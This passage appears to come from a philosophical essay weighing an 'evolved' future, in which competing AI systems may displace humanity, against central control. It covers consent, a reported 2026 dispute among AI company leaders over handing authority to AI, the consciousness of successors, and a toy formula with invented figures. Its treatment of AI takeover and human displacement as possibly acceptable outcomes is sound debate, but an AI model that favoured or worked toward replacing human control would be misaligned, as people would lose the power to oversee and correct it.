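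Defenders of open competition are right that people should be able to correct their values, but this requires not only rivals but also time to think, evidence about what life is like for others, and someone with enough power to act on what they learn. A narrow ban on agents that only want to grow could protect these conditions and still leave almost every other question open. Even this ban would impose some values on everyone, though far fewer than a complete plan for the future would.

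### Consent and the dispute of November 2026

The people alive today have not agreed to an evolved future. Losing control of the future could wrong them even if it turned out well, just as a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs that patient even if the operation succeeds. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) raises a related objection to plans to let a benevolent AI direct the future. She questions what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would get to consent to it.

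Consent can't settle the question alone. Stone Age people never agreed to the shift to farming, and future generations never agree to the world they inherit. Central control over competition would also be imposed on people who oppose it. Lack of consent is therefore a stronger objection to displacing people who are alive now than to slow change over many centuries. Shiller avoids this objection by leaving everyone free to have children, but humanity would then die out only if nearly everyone went along with his proposal.

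In November 2026, the leaders of the main AI companies argued publicly about a similar issue, whether humanity should hand authority to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). The report also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including that society would want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI, but that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less well. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for people to keep control of the future.

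Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that efficiency does not justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that carries out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writings still imply support for a handover.

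A deliberate handover would not by itself be an evolutionary future, because people would have chosen it. But competition could produce much the same result without anyone choosing it. Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car or drug, but less clear when every company and ministry has handed AI whole tasks, one after another, because its rivals did, and nobody understands the work well enough to take it back.

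In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that many people in the industry expect AI to take over the running of society because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it would be good. He urged his audience to reject this consensus. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies to such critics that every alternative that he knows of is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence.

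### Three questions that decide the verdict

Much of the disagreement about an evolved future depends on whether its inhabitants would be conscious. Bostrom sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind made of neurons and one made of silicon, as long as both are conscious. Most of the arguments for welcoming successors fail if those successors are not conscious, though consciousness alone would not make the future good, because conscious beings can suffer. A mistake about whether they are conscious could also be permanent, since no one would be left to regret it if unconscious machines replaced everyone.

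A further question is whether value depends on human preferences. Three common views lead to different verdicts:

| View of value | What follows for an evolved future |
|---|---|
| Some things, such as happiness and knowledge, are good whoever has them | It is good to the extent that competition preserves these things |
| Value depends on what humans want, or would want after careful thought | It is probably a great loss, unless humans want their successors to live in their own way |
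| It is good when any agent gets what it wants | It could be very good, even if the agents only want paper clips |

The last view is the most favourable to competition, since markets are good at giving agents what they want. But as Carlsmith points out, markets respond to those who can pay. Two unconscious AIs, one that wants staples and one that wants paper clips, could trade with each other very successfully while everyone else's wants went unmet.

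Objective moral truths, if they exist, wouldn't necessarily make an evolved future good. Assadi mentions the possibility that future minds will discover such truths, as they will surely improve on our physics. Competition selects against errors in physics because, for example, a badly designed spacecraft won't reach its destination. But it selects against moral errors only when they happen to put an agent at a disadvantage, and a mind can also know what is right without doing it.

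The verdict finally depends on what central control would be like. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 and an evolved one is worth E. An attempt at control produces the best future with probability p and otherwise ends in a tyranny worth T. Control is the better bet if

p > (E − T) / (100 − T)

These figures are invented, but they show how the answers interact:

| Worth of an evolved future (E) | Worth of a tyranny (T) | Chance of success that control needs |
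|---|---|---|
| 5 | −20 | 21% |
| 20 | −20 | 33% |
| 40 | −20 | 50% |
| 40 | −100 | 70% |

Someone who expects conscious, fairly happy successors and fears a cruel world government should therefore accept a lot of competition, while someone who expects machines without consciousness should be willing to take considerable risks to prevent them. The value of E already includes the uncertainty about consciousness. For example, if an evolved future would be worth 40 with conscious inhabitants and nothing without them, and the two outcomes are equally likely, the value of E is 20.

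The calculation leaves out milder forms of control, such as Carlsmith's ban on locust-like agents, which might prevent the worst outcomes with less risk of tyranny. It also leaves out the option of delaying the decision until people understand consciousness better. If they can delay, they can still let their successors compete freely later, but they may not be able to stop a competition that has already begun.
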